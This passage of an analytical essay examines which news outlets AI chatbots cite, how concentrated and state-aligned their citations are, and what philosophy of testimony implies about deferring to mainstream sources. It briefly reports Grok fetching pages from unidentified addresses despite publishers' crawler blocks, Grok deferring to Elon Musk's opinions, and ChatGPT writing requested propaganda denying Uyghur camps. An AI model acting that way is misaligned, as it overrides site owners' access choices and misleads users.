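Two features of the test may have made the chatbots look worse in Hindi than they are. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which could have steered searches towards English pages. The BBC's Hindi service also covers more local events, and the chatbots did poorly on questions about those in every language.

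Different chatbots also cite different news outlets. On Arabic questions, GPT-4o mini relied mainly on Al Jazeera, and most of its other citations were to two Egyptian newspapers and the Arabic service of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. On Hindi questions, Claude cited Aaj Tak more than any other outlet. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tells users that their choice of chatbot affects which outlets their news comes from.

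### How concentrated are the citations?

A chatbot could cite plenty of domestic news and still take nearly all of it from one company. Competition regulators measure this kind of dominance with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage share of a market:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. The index is 10,000 when one company has the whole market and approaches zero when many small companies split it. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index.

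Take an invented country with four newspapers, and compare the visits they get from readers with the citations they get from a chatbot.

| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Paper D | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3,000 |
| Citations | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 4,350 |

Visits are as concentrated as if they were split evenly among 3.3 papers, and citations as if they were split evenly among 2.3, so citations are 1.45 times as concentrated. Ownership can also change the measured concentration. If one company owns papers C and D, the index for visits rises to 3,400, even though readers visit the same sites.

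*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) uses Wikipedia and Wikidata to identify the owners of 9,761 news sites and calculates the index for 77 countries. The median country had the equivalent of 4.5 equal-sized owners. In the 42 countries with the best data, the median was 5.8, and the four largest owners typically received 72% of the traffic. Journalists in more concentrated markets also reported more pressure from owners (a correlation of 0.32 across 55 countries).

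A country can have a low concentration index without having a free press. Turkey scores 1,360, lower than Britain's 1,877, but its press freedom score is 29. Britain's index is high largely because the BBC gets 40% of news traffic. The index counts private owners separately even if they all support the same president, and it treats an independent public broadcaster like any other large company. The ownership records are also incomplete, which tends to make poorly covered countries look more concentrated than they are.

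Carragher and Carley then compared traffic with citations, using counts from the marketing company Ahrefs. The ratios below are medians across countries, and a ratio above 1 means citations are more concentrated than traffic.

| System | Ratio by outlet | Ratio by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
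| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

Chatbots cite only a few pages per answer, so some extra concentration of citations may be unavoidable. But popularity doesn't fully explain which outlets they cite. The most cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries, and different chatbots' citations were more alike than their shared link to traffic would predict.

Carragher and Carley estimate that Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner, raises the American index by 9.9%. By comparison, the index would rise by 33.3% if all search traffic passed through Google's AI summaries and followed their citations. The second figure is hypothetical, because nobody has shown that traffic will follow citations, and few readers click on them.

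### Do chatbots prefer state media?

Waight and colleagues found that models' answers about unfree governments are more favorable in those countries' own languages, and citations might show the same pattern. Carragher and Carley tested this with Search Arena, a collection of questions people asked AI search systems. They took questions that users in 16 countries wrote in their national language and counted the citations to each country's own outlets.

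Chatbots cited state-controlled outlets 1.01 times as often as their traffic would predict, and commercial outlets with a similar share of traffic 0.61 times as often. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the paper's main result, that chatbots cite state outlets 1.65 times as often as comparable commercial ones. The gap arises almost entirely because commercial outlets were cited less than their traffic would predict.

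This result comes mainly from Russia and China, which supplied 1,726 of the 2,961 citations, and 391 of the 426 that went to state outlets, in the ten countries for which the paper gives figures.

| Country | Citations to domestic outlets | Of which state-controlled | State outlets, actual ÷ predicted | Matched commercial outlets, actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,037 | 233 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
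| China | 689 | 158 | 1.37 | 0.59 |
| Vietnam | 625 | 16 | 3.46 | 0.57 |
| Turkey | 74 | 2 | 2.13 | 0.90 |
| Hungary | 55 | 0 | 0 | 1.51 |

Even in Russia, state outlets got fewer citations than their traffic would predict, though commercial outlets fell further short. Hungary's state outlets got none, but their traffic would predict only about two, so this means little. Vietnam's figures depend on doubtful labels. Outlets labeled as state media get less than 1% of the country's news traffic, but Vietnam doesn't allow privately owned newspapers, so many of the "commercial" outlets must also answer to the state.

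Other tests in the same paper found no preference for state media. In the Ahrefs data, which come mostly from questions in English, none of the five systems typically cited state-controlled outlets more than the outlets' traffic predicts. When the researchers gave every country equal weight in the Search Arena data, state outlets were cited more than predicted in seven countries and less in three, a split that could easily be chance.

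The effect of language is better supported. When users asked in the national language, 16.7% of citations to these countries' outlets were to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English did, and questions in Chinese produced 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media. Some of this is unsurprising, since a search in Russian finds Russian pages.

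### The "57 percent" memo

*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports a much more alarming figure, finding "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of the responses ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to questions about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan in the autumn of 2025. The memo was published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that argues for tougher American policies towards Iran, Russia and China. It is advocacy, and in it the foundation asks AI companies to rank state-aligned outlets lower and the government to write stricter purchasing rules. The foundation also publishes its questions and the shortcomings of its method, so readers can check the claim.

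Most of the 57% depends on Al Jazeera, which the chatbots cited 228 times. FDD's staff decided which outlets were state-aligned, but the State Media Monitor also puts Al Jazeera in that group, as does *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of the quality of chatbots' news answers. Experts who applied the *NewsBench* label to new sources agreed only moderately, though, scoring 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

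FDD's wording is harder to defend. It describes the sources as propaganda aligned with the interests of "U.S. adversaries", but its list includes outlets from Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Singapore, which all have close ties with the U.S., and from Turkey, a NATO ally. The list also includes several Chinese embassies and China's foreign ministry, which is an excellent source for one of the questions asked, "What is China's position on the Ukraine war?"

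About two thirds of the questions were deliberately slanted, such as one about "liberated Mariupol". The slant doesn't fully explain the citations, since chatbots also cited Al Jazeera on 70% of the neutral questions about Gaza. If each chatbot got every question, there were about 520 answers, and Al Jazeera's 228 citations are too few to reach the 52% that FDD reports. FDD was probably counting questions on which at least one of the three chatbots cited the network. If it counted the 57% in the same way, someone using a single chatbot would see these sources less than 57% of the time.

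In an appendix to the memo, FDD repeated its neutral questions through the interface that developers use and found far fewer state-aligned sources than in the ordinary apps. Al Jazeera was cited for 45% of the Gaza questions, down from 70%, and citations of Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency fell from 14 to 2. Some of the difference may be due to updates the companies made to their products while FDD was collecting answers. Kerche's and Suzgun's teams both used developer interfaces, so their figures may also differ from what people see in the apps.

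### How the findings fit together

Chatbots can cite fewer domestic outlets and more state media at the same time, because the studies compare different things. Suppose a search engine returns 100 links about an event, of which 41 are to domestic outlets, and 4 of those 41 are to state-controlled ones. If a chatbot returns 30 domestic links, including 5 to state outlets, there are 11 fewer domestic links, but state media's share of them rises from 10% to 17%.

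These numbers are invented, because no study has measured both effects together. Kerche and colleagues didn't separate state outlets from private ones, and Carragher and Carley didn't include foreign outlets in their comparison. The evidence that local users lose domestic news is stronger, at least in Latin America. State media may gain only in countries with large state outlets, since none of the 258 citations to Brazilian outlets in the Search Arena data went to state-controlled ones.

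If both effects hold in Serbia, someone in Belgrade who asks a chatbot about Novi Sad in Serbian would see more of the Associated Press and less of the Serbian press than on Google. Government-controlled outlets would also make up a larger share of the Serbian coverage that remains. The answer might then contrast an American account with the Serbian government's and include little from N1. These sources could also change which claims the chatbot supports, because models that read only one government's outlets about a disputed territory moved towards that government's claims.

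### Why some outlets get cited

Chatbots probably cite foreign outlets over local ones mainly because some countries publish little online. Chatbots usually rely on existing search engines, which can't return pages that don't exist or that they have indexed badly. This fits the low domestic shares in Latin American countries with few websites, and the trouble even Grok had with the BBC's Hindi pages. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, more than 70% of all errors came from finding no useful page or finding the wrong one.

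Crawler blocks probably affect which kind of outlet gets cited more than which country's. A site can ask some companies' crawlers to stay away and admit others, and it can refuse crawlers that collect training text, those that fetch pages for live answers, or both. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, checked the instructions that about 3,700 sites give to crawlers. They found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, up from 23% in September 2023. Among misinformation sites, 9.1% did.

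State outlets, like misinformation sites, tend to stay open to crawlers. FDD attributes Al Jazeera's success to this openness, since the network has no paywall, admits the main search crawlers and has more than a million free articles online. The explanation is plausible, but FDD doesn't test it. It wouldn't explain why chatbots give a Peruvian user so much American news, because American newspapers use paywalls and block crawlers too.

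A publisher's block on crawlers works only if the crawlers obey it. Suzgun and colleagues cite a test by the security company DataDome in which asking Grok to open one page produced 16 requests from 12 internet addresses, none identified as Grok's. A publisher that blocks crawlers may therefore disappear from the answers of chatbots whose companies obey the block, while Grok continues to cite it.

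Commercial agreements can also determine which outlets chatbots cite. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, found that ChatGPT's answers on British news never cited the BBC, which has by far the largest share of the country's online news traffic. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to licensing. Koskie also found that Copilot seemed to promote outlets that have commercial relationships with Microsoft, according to conference notes on snurb.info (2025).

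An independent outlet in a captured media market therefore has to choose between protecting its income and letting chatbots find its reporting. If N1 blocked crawlers, a chatbot searching in Serbian would find less criticism of the government. The state-aligned agency Tanjug would have little reason to block them.

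## When is it reasonable to defer to a mainstream, and when to doubt it?

A chatbot that searches in Serbian for news about Novi Sad may find six outlets that all report the same thing. The strength of that evidence depends on why the outlets agree. Philosophers have long argued about when people should believe what others tell them, and their arguments apply with more force to a language model, which can't go to Novi Sad to check.

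### When agreement counts as evidence

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone without expertise should choose between experts who contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that such a novice could use:

- the experts' arguments, and how well each expert answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what others in the field think of the experts, including the qualifications they have given them
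- the experts' interests and biases
- how often the experts have been right before

An instruction to trust the mainstream relies mostly on agreement, which is easy to count, but Goldman thinks counting often misleads. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word, even though each is as reliable as the guru. Likewise, hearing a rumour from a fourth person is no extra reason to believe it if all four just repeated the same story.

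Goldman proves the point with probabilities. A report supports a claim to the extent that the report is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false, and the ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. If outlet X has already reported an event, the ratio that outlet Y adds is:

ratio added by Y = P(Y reports it, given that X did and it happened) ÷ P(Y reports it, given that X did and it didn't happen)

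An outlet that always copies X has a probability of 100% on both lines, so its ratio is 1 and it adds nothing. A newspaper that reprints 40% of an agency's true stories and 40% of its false ones also has a ratio of 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds something only if it is less likely to repeat X's report when the report is false, for example because it sent its own reporter or because its editors look for weaknesses in a story before they run it.

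### Six reports, worked through

Suppose a model starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that protesters set fire to a police car, and then finds six outlets reporting that they did. The calculation is easiest with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and Bayes' rule says that each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

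To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one.

If the six outlets are independent, and each is four times as likely to report the fire if it happened than if it didn't, their reports multiply the odds by 4 six times, or by 4,096. The new odds are 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%.

Now suppose all six reprinted one news agency's report, and the agency is four times more likely to report the fire if it happened than if it didn't. The first copy multiplies the odds by 4, and the other five don't change them. The odds become 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%.

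In a third country, the interior ministry sends all six outlets a script. The ministry wants people to believe there was a fire whether or not there was one, so it is only 1.5 times as likely to send the script if the story is true as if it is false. The odds that the story is true rise to 0.375, a probability of about 27%.

Many real markets fall in between. Suppose one outlet carries the agency's report, and the other five check the agency's stories before reprinting them, so that they print 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. Each reprint then multiplies the ratio by 1.5. If the five check separately and all reprint the story, the combined ratio is 4 × 1.5⁵, or about 30, and the probability that the story is true is 88%. Even fairly weak checking adds a lot of evidence when several newsrooms do it.

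The model's input may be the same six web pages in all these cases. Telling them apart requires knowing where each outlet got the story, whether the outlet was free to omit it, and how often the original source is right about this kind of subject. Shared wording is a useful clue, which Waight and colleagues used to trace Chinese scripts across the web. But an outlet can rewrite a script, and independent newspapers reprint agency copy word for word every day.

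The same reasoning applies when outlets report nothing. Suppose a free outlet would report the fire 60% of the time if it happened and 15% of the time if it didn't, so a report is again four times as likely if the story is true. Silence is then 0.47 times as likely if the story is true as if it is false (40% against 85%). Six silent outlets, if independent, lower the probability of the fire from 20% to about 0.3%. But if the outlets have orders not to mention the protests, they are silent either way, and the probability stays at 20%. A model would therefore be wrong to take the near-silence of much of the Hungarian press as a sign that little was happening in Serbia.

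### What an editor's choice adds

The philosopher David Coady thinks Goldman goes too far. In *When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007), he argues that the principle behind the guru example isn't true in general, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book of that name, finds the argument persuasive and explains that people can have "meta-expertise", the ability to tell who is an expert. Most climate scientists haven't repeated the work of the colleagues they rely on, but they know enough to judge whose work is sound. So when they accept these colleagues' results and reject the dissenters', their judgement is evidence, even if most of them are relying on the same few colleagues.

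An editor who chooses a news agency may have meta-expertise too. If six competing editors all pay for the same agency after years of seeing which agencies had to retract stories, their choice is some evidence that the agency is reliable. Suppose the model then treats the agency as nine times as likely to report a true event as a false one, instead of four. The probability that the fire happened rises from 50% to 69%.

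Goldman and Coady can both be right. Once you know how reliable the agency is, further copies of its story add no evidence, as Goldman says. If you don't yet know, the fact that competent people rely on it is some evidence that it is reliable. But this holds only if editors are free to choose their sources. If an outlet has to print the ministry's script, you can't infer from its doing so whether the ministry is reliable.

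Coady also accepts that Goldman's principle has some truth, and uses research on information cascades to explain it. In a cascade, people see what others decided before them and go along with it, setting aside their own information. Agreement among many people can then depend on what the first two or three thought. This could easily happen among newsrooms that watch each other closely.

Coady argues similarly that rumours usually become more credible as they spread, because people tend not to pass on what they find implausible. Alexandra objects that people judge plausibility by what they already believe. In medieval Europe, the story that Jews murdered Christian children spread widely among people who hated Jews, and its spread was no evidence for it. Workplace rumours, however, tend to be accurate, probably because the people who pass them on have something to lose and can often check them.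 Repetition of a news story is therefore evidence that it is true when the people repeating it have both the means and a motive to reject it if it is false.

### Official stories and the people who doubt them

The philosopher Neil Levy makes the strongest case for deference. In *Radically Socialized Knowledge and Conspiracy Theories* (2007), he points out that a typical conspiracy theory conflicts with the account of the relevant epistemic authorities, the people and institutions that society recognises as experts on the question. He argues that accepting such a theory is almost never rational, for intellectuals as well as laypeople. Many kinds of knowledge are available only to members of a community of enquirers. Someone who embraces a conspiracy theory risks being cut off from that community, and so from the means of finding out whether the theory is true.

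Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, extends this to people who investigate for themselves. Conspiracy theorists often research diligently. Some online groups that opposed Covid-19 measures held tutorials on analysing data and banned links to outsiders' interpretations. Levy objects that expertise is very narrow, so a diligent amateur can easily go wrong, as can an expert from a neighbouring field. People who rely on themselves do worse than those who defer to a reliable authority, and on average no better than those who defer to an unreliable one.

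Coady observes in *Are Conspiracy Theorists Irrational?* that an official account can itself allege a conspiracy, and that only the unofficial alternative then gets called a conspiracy theory. Vučić's claim that foreigners organised the Serbian protests, for example, was an official account that alleged a secret foreign plot. Coady concludes that conspiracy theorists, on the best definitions of the term, don't deserve their reputation for irrationality.

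Levy would answer that the argument for deference doesn't cover Vučić's government, because it isn't an epistemic authority on who organised the protests. This is a fair answer, but we still have to decide who the authorities are. Dentith (2018) makes this point against Levy in *Expertise and conspiracy theories*. An account's official status shows only that some influential institution has endorsed it, possibly for political reasons. In the 1930s the Dewey Commission, an unofficial inquiry, concluded that Stalin's Moscow Trials were staged. The Soviet government called the commission's findings disinformation and a conspiracy theory, though they were largely right.

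Dentith adds that conspiracy theories have few or no accredited experts. The evidence for one may come from physics, political science and psychology, and specialists can judge the parts in their own fields, but no single group can judge the whole. The people whose judgement carries weight are often investigative reporters or officials, whose standing comes from recognition rather than formal accreditation. Similarly, there is no institute of experts on whether foreigners secretly paid for a demonstration.

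*The Applied Epistemology of Official Stories* (Hayward, 2023) reports that Levy has since stated the condition more exactly. We should defer to institutions that claim to deserve deference if and only if "the other institutions of civil society accept this claim". This rules out deferring to the official account of the Moscow Trials, because the Soviet Union had no independent institutions whose acceptance would have meant anything.

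Hayward isn't satisfied, because interest groups and governments can capture those other institutions too. Hayward also points out that people rarely use the phrase "official story" for announcements nobody disputes, such as the rule that British drivers keep left. The good record of these routine announcements is therefore little evidence about the few that a serious part of the public rejects, and those need checking case by case. Someone on Levy's side might be slower to treat a public challenge as a warning sign, since people also challenge the moon landings. Still, Hayward's argument shows that a general record of reliability can't settle a particular dispute.

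Hayward thinks most philosophers in this debate would accept that official accounts are about as reliable as they can be in a society with transparent government, a robustly free press and institutions that no special interest dominates. They disagree about how close real countries come to this. Coady doubts that any society has ever reached, or will ever reach, the point where it is almost always rational to believe official stories, while Levy has a higher opinion of the institutions in countries like Britain and Australia. Applying Levy's condition also requires the same knowledge as Goldman's arithmetic, because other institutions' acceptance of an official story counts as evidence only if they could have rejected it.

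### One rule for every country

A developer who writes a single rule for the whole world can't supply this knowledge. The table applies three such rules to the burning police car. A model that trusts the mainstream treats each outlet as independent and four times as likely to report a true story as a false one. A model that doubts the mainstream could ignore the outlets, or treat each report as equally strong evidence that the story is false.

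| | Six independent outlets | Six copies of one agency | Six copies of a ministry script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 99.9% | 50% | 27% |
| Trust every outlet | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Ignore every outlet | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Believe the opposite | 0.006% | 0.006% | 0.006% |

Trusting every outlet works perfectly in the first country and fails badly in the third, where the model becomes almost certain of something that is probably false. Ignoring every outlet loses little information where the ministry writes the news, but it discards excellent evidence where newsrooms are independent. Believing the opposite of what outlets report is wrong in every country in this example. It would make sense only for a source that is more likely to report a claim when it is false than when it is true. Even habitual propagandists are seldom that unreliable, because true stories often suit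 them too.

The numbers are invented, so the sizes of these errors mean nothing. But any fixed rule gives the same answer for the same six pages, even though the correct answer differs between countries. A developer could avoid such errors only if its users all asked about the same kind of media system.

### Mistakes that free presses share

News outlets in a free press can also make the same mistake, as many American outlets did about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. Levy suggests that experts may have only appeared to agree in that case, and notes that experts who need access to officials may be unwilling to contradict them.

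The best reply is that the argument depends on independent sources, and reporters in a free press may still all rely on the same intelligence briefing. On that subject, a model should count their reports as one source.

Even a small risk of a shared source matters a great deal. The six free outlets each report a true event 60% of the time and a false one 15% of the time. If there is a 5% chance that all six relied on a single source with those same rates, the probability of the fire drops from 99.9% to 71%. The drop is large because six independent outlets would all report a true story only about 5% of the time, whereas six outlets with a common source always agree. Complete agreement is therefore a sign of a shared source. It is less suspicious when the event is so big that each outlet would report it 95% of the time if it happened and 24% of the time if it didn't. A report is still about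 four times likelier when the story is true, but the probability of the fire is now 94%, with the same 5% chance of a shared source.

A model should rarely be 99.9% sure of something just because newspapers agree on it. A free press still has an advantage, because its journalists can publish corrections, as the New York Times did in 2004. Readers of government-scripted news may not see a correction until the government changes.

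### State outlets with nothing to gain

A state outlet can be reliable when its government has no stake in the subject. For example, there is no need to doubt Tanjug, Serbia's state-aligned news agency, on the result of a handball match. A rule that discounted everything from controlled media would lose a lot of accurate information, especially in languages where those outlets publish much of what is online.

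This objection is correct, and the remedy is to judge an outlet's reliability separately for each subject. Goldman includes interests among the five kinds of evidence for this reason, and cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The whole gap needn't be bias, because companies may also sponsor studies of drugs that look more promising. But someone who knew nothing about oncology could reasonably read the two groups of studies differently.

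A controlled outlet can even be more convincing than a free one when it reports something against its controller's interests. Suppose a ministry has a 10% chance of admitting that its officers started the fire if they did, and a 0.1% chance of saying so if they didn't. An admission is then 100 times as likely if they did, so one report of it raises the probability that they did from 20% to 96%.

It is harder to tell when a government has a stake in a subject. The renovation of Novi Sad's railway station was construction news until the canopy fell, then became the most political subject in the country. A model that had learned to trust state outlets on railways would have needed to detect the change. Outlets may also build a reputation for accuracy on sport and weather and then exploit it in their political coverage, so accuracy on harmless subjects shouldn't raise a model's trust on sensitive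 ones by much.

### Who judges which press is free

Whoever decides which outlets are independent also relies on some mainstream. If a developer in California uses American newspapers and a press freedom score from Paris, a Serbian or Indian critic can fairly say that the model still defers to the West, only less openly. Levy faces the same circularity in advising laypeople to decide whom to believe by doing "shallow research", such as reading an encyclopaedia article or a historian's popular book, because this assumes that mainstream sources are broadly reliable. Levy concedes that such research can go wrong in a badly organised environment, where someone with true beliefs about climate change might lose them by reading the opinion pages of the Wall Street Journal.

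Goldman's partial solution is to check experts' track records. An ordinary person in 2001 could not tell whether an eclipse would be visible in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to see for themselves. A novice can therefore check an expert's past predictions without becoming an expert or asking another authority whom to trust.

Some news can be checked against later events, such as whether a station reopened on the announced date or whether a party won an election. A critic in Belgrade and a developer in California could go through the same list of past claims and largely agree on which outlets got them right, even if they disagreed about whether the country is free. They could also agree on whether six articles share their wording, who owns the outlets, and whether any of the outlets has ever published something that embarrassed its own government.

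Track records can't show who was right about whether the students deserved to win, because no later event settles that. A government that controls statistics and courts can also keep the facts from coming out. And people still have to choose which past claims to check, though it is much easier to argue about a published list than about a whole country's reputation. Using checkable claims therefore reduces the circularity but probably can't remove it entirely.

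### Doubt without a better source

A person who stops trusting the newspapers can decide to have no opinion about the police car, but most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested usually picked an answer anyway. If a model discounts one group of sources and still answers, the other sources have more influence on its answer, whether or not they are reliable.

Suppose there are 100 web pages about the fire, 60 from independent newspapers, 30 from state outlets and 10 from anonymous Telegram channels. A model that weighs all pages equally is then told to doubt the mainstream, and it cuts each newspaper page to a quarter of its weight. The newspapers now count for 15 pages out of a total of 55. The state outlets' share rises from 30% to 55%, and the Telegram channels' share from 10% to 18%, although nobody told the model to trust either of them more.

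Real models don't simply add up pages, but the effect should go in the same direction whenever the doubted sources were the main counterweight to something else. The model is left with whatever is plentiful and easy to reach, which on the open web favours outlets that don't charge readers or block crawlers. Grok, told to distrust the press, turned to Elon Musk's opinions. Doubting every source equally helps only if the model also becomes less confident in its answer, because cutting the weight of all 100 pages to a quarter leaves their shares unchanged.

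Instead of deferring to a mainstream, a model could examine the evidence itself. Levy's warning about amateurs applies less to models in science and statistics, since current models know far more about most technical fields than a layperson does. A model can check whether a paper's figures support its conclusion, but for most news it can only choose between other people's reports.

When a model does check an expert consensus, Levy's advice to laypeople is a reasonable guide. Levy recommends investigating official accounts mainly to understand them, and treating a mismatch as probably one's own mistake. A pupil whose classroom experiment contradicts Hooke's law, the rule that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, should likewise suspect the experiment first. If enough attempts of different kinds fail to confirm an account, they begin to count against it, and they do so sooner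 on questions that outsiders can investigate than on subjects like string theory. But Levy's advice is for subjects that many diverse experts have already examined closely, and a ministry script that six newspapers printed this morning hasn't had that scrutiny.

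## Who gains power over belief from each choice of country?

A rule about which outlets a model should trust also affects whose accounts its users hear. Two models could both describe the burning police car correctly, one by relying on the interior ministry's press office and the other on a reporter in the crowd. If they did this every day, the first model would give the ministry more influence, and the second would give reporters more.

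Epistemic power is the ability to shape what other people believe and whom they consider credible. A teacher exercises it by explaining an answer to a class and by telling the class which pupil is usually right. Editors exercise it when they choose what to report and whom to quote. AI developers now have it too, because their models answer questions and select the news outlets those answers rely on.

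Much of this power comes from controlling evidence. Philosophers call a one-sided ability to control someone's evidence "epistemic domination". *On Epistemic Domination* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of a dog owner who doesn't want you to know the dog's name, and who can keep quiet and discourage others from telling you. Epistemic domination isn't always harmful, since parents have it over small children. Because it is an ability, a company can have it without using it to mislead anyone.

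### Disbelief and missing words

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the British philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) argues that a hearer who gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice wrongs the speaker as a source of knowledge. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) illustrates this injustice with Flint, Michigan, a poor and mostly Black city that began taking its water from the polluted Flint River in 2014. Officials dismissed residents who complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage. The story drew national attention only after academic researchers found high levels of lead.

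A model could easily have made the same mistake. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested ranked government sources first and private individuals near the bottom, so they would probably have believed the officials.

Fricker's other kind is hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of sexual harassment before it had a name, when women who had left jobs because of it struggled to explain why. Activists in Ithaca, New York, began using the term in 1975, and that August the New York Times could report on sexual harassment at work as a single problem, where earlier a reporter would have had only unrelated personal complaints.

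Sometimes a group has a concept that outsiders lack. Serbia's students ran their protests through plenums, open assemblies that vote on every decision and have no leader. A foreign reporter who keeps looking for the movement's leader will describe it badly, even if the students repeatedly explain how plenums work.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson points out that people who mostly talk to each other come to see the world alike and to trust each other's word. This is harmless until the groups are unequal and live apart. Then the stronger group neither believes nor understands the weaker one. An American company whose staff and raters mostly read American news could end up neither believing nor understanding Serbs, even without any prejudice against them.

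### Applying the idea to models

Kay and colleagues identify four ways in which generative AI can produce such injustices:

- A model repeats prejudices from its training data.
- People use a model to fabricate material that discredits others.
- A model lacks the concepts or cultural knowledge to represent a group's experience.
- Some groups get worse information than others, for instance because of their language.

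One example Kay and colleagues give is a 2023 test in which NewsGuard asked ChatGPT to write propaganda from the Chinese Communist Party's point of view, denying the allegations about internment camps for Uyghurs. ChatGPT complied. Kay and colleagues call this "state-sponsored testimonial injustice" because it contradicts the many witnesses who have described the camps. The example is weak because NewsGuard had asked for propaganda, and they acknowledge that the test only simulated misinformation. A much better example would be a model that gave Beijing's account to someone who asked an ordinary question.

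The philosopher Thomas Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, accepts all four and adds a fifth, the gradual erasure of a culture's own concepts. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT questions such as "What gives life to the body?" None of the answers used the concepts of the Akan people of West Africa, who call this *okra*. Mollema doesn't think ChatGPT should answer in Akan terms by default. The test shows which concepts ChatGPT uses by default, but to show erasure, one would have to study whether Akan people use their own concepts less than before.

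The harder problem is that all these accounts assume we know how much credibility each speaker deserves. Low credibility alone doesn't prove an injustice. A model that doubts a truthful witness wrongs that witness, but one that doubts Vučić's claims about a foreign plot may just be weighing the evidence properly. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) observes that algorithmic fairness researchers rarely measure epistemic injustice, and proposes treating it as a shortfall in some good and tracking how that good is distributed over time. To apply this to credibility, someone would still have to set the level below which a speaker has too little.

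One part of the complaint still holds despite this objection. *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice* (Miragoli, 2024) uses the term "epistemic conformism" for treating information as relevant only because it is statistically dominant. By Goldman's reasoning, this also miscounts the evidence, since an account can dominate the web because people copied it. A model that avoided conformism would be more accurate and fairer to people who publish little.

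### The fight at UNESCO

Governments argued about nearly the same question in the 1970s at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Four Western news agencies supplied most of the world's foreign news: the Associated Press and United Press International from the United States, Reuters from Britain and Agence France-Presse from France. A newspaper reader in Lagos often learned about Nairobi from a story edited in London.

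Mustapha Masmoudi, Tunisia's secretary of state for information, complained that the big news agencies produced almost 80% of the world's news but gave only 20% to 30% of their coverage to developing countries, where nearly three quarters of humanity lived. The 80% was a rough figure, but few people disputed that the agencies dominated. Critics also said that coverage of developing countries dwelt on coups and disasters. Developing countries called for a "New World Information and Communication Order" in which news would flow in both directions.

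Some of them had already started building an alternative. In 1975 Yugoslavia's state news agency, Tanjug, began redistributing stories from other non-aligned countries, meaning countries outside the American and Soviet blocs. But most agencies in this pool belonged to governments, and they sent a lot of stories about official speeches and ministers' visits.

Western governments and publishers feared that officials would use the new order to control the press. They had good reason, because in 1976 the Soviet Union backed a draft UNESCO declaration with a clause making states responsible for what their media did abroad. The clause would have given governments an excuse to supervise their reporters. UNESCO removed it before adopting the declaration in 1978.

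By then UNESCO had asked a commission led by Seán MacBride, an Irish politician and Nobel Peace Prize winner, to study the subject. Its 16 members included the novelist Gabriel García Márquez and the head of the Soviet news agency TASS. Their report, *Many Voices, One World* (1980), urged developing countries to build strong national news agencies and criticised the concentration of the media in a few companies. But the commission was much more liberal than its critics suggested. It also called for an end to censorship and for foreign correspondents to have access to a government's opponents, and it declined to recommend licensing journalists.

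The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 and Britain left a year later. Both objected to the proposed information order and to the agency's spending, management and politics. Britain returned in 1997 and the United States in 2003.

The complaint about the agencies was justified, and so was the fear of the remedy. Several governments that demanded balance in international news did not allow it in their own press, and Masmoudi's Tunisia was a one-party state at the time. Local journalists had different interests from either side. In 1991, African newspaper journalists meeting in Windhoek, Namibia, called for a press free from government and economic control and for an end to monopolies of every kind. "More weight for domestic sources" could favor those journalists or the ministers who censored them, and the governments at UNESCO had mostly represented the ministers' interests.

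### How many people use chatbots for news

Chatbots don't yet have nearly the reach the agencies had. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which covers 48 markets and more than 97,000 people, reports that 10% use chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier. The figure is 14% in South Korea, 12% in Greece and 4% in Britain, the lowest of all. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. People who use chatbots for news also tend to read a lot of other news, which should limit how far any one answer can mislead them.

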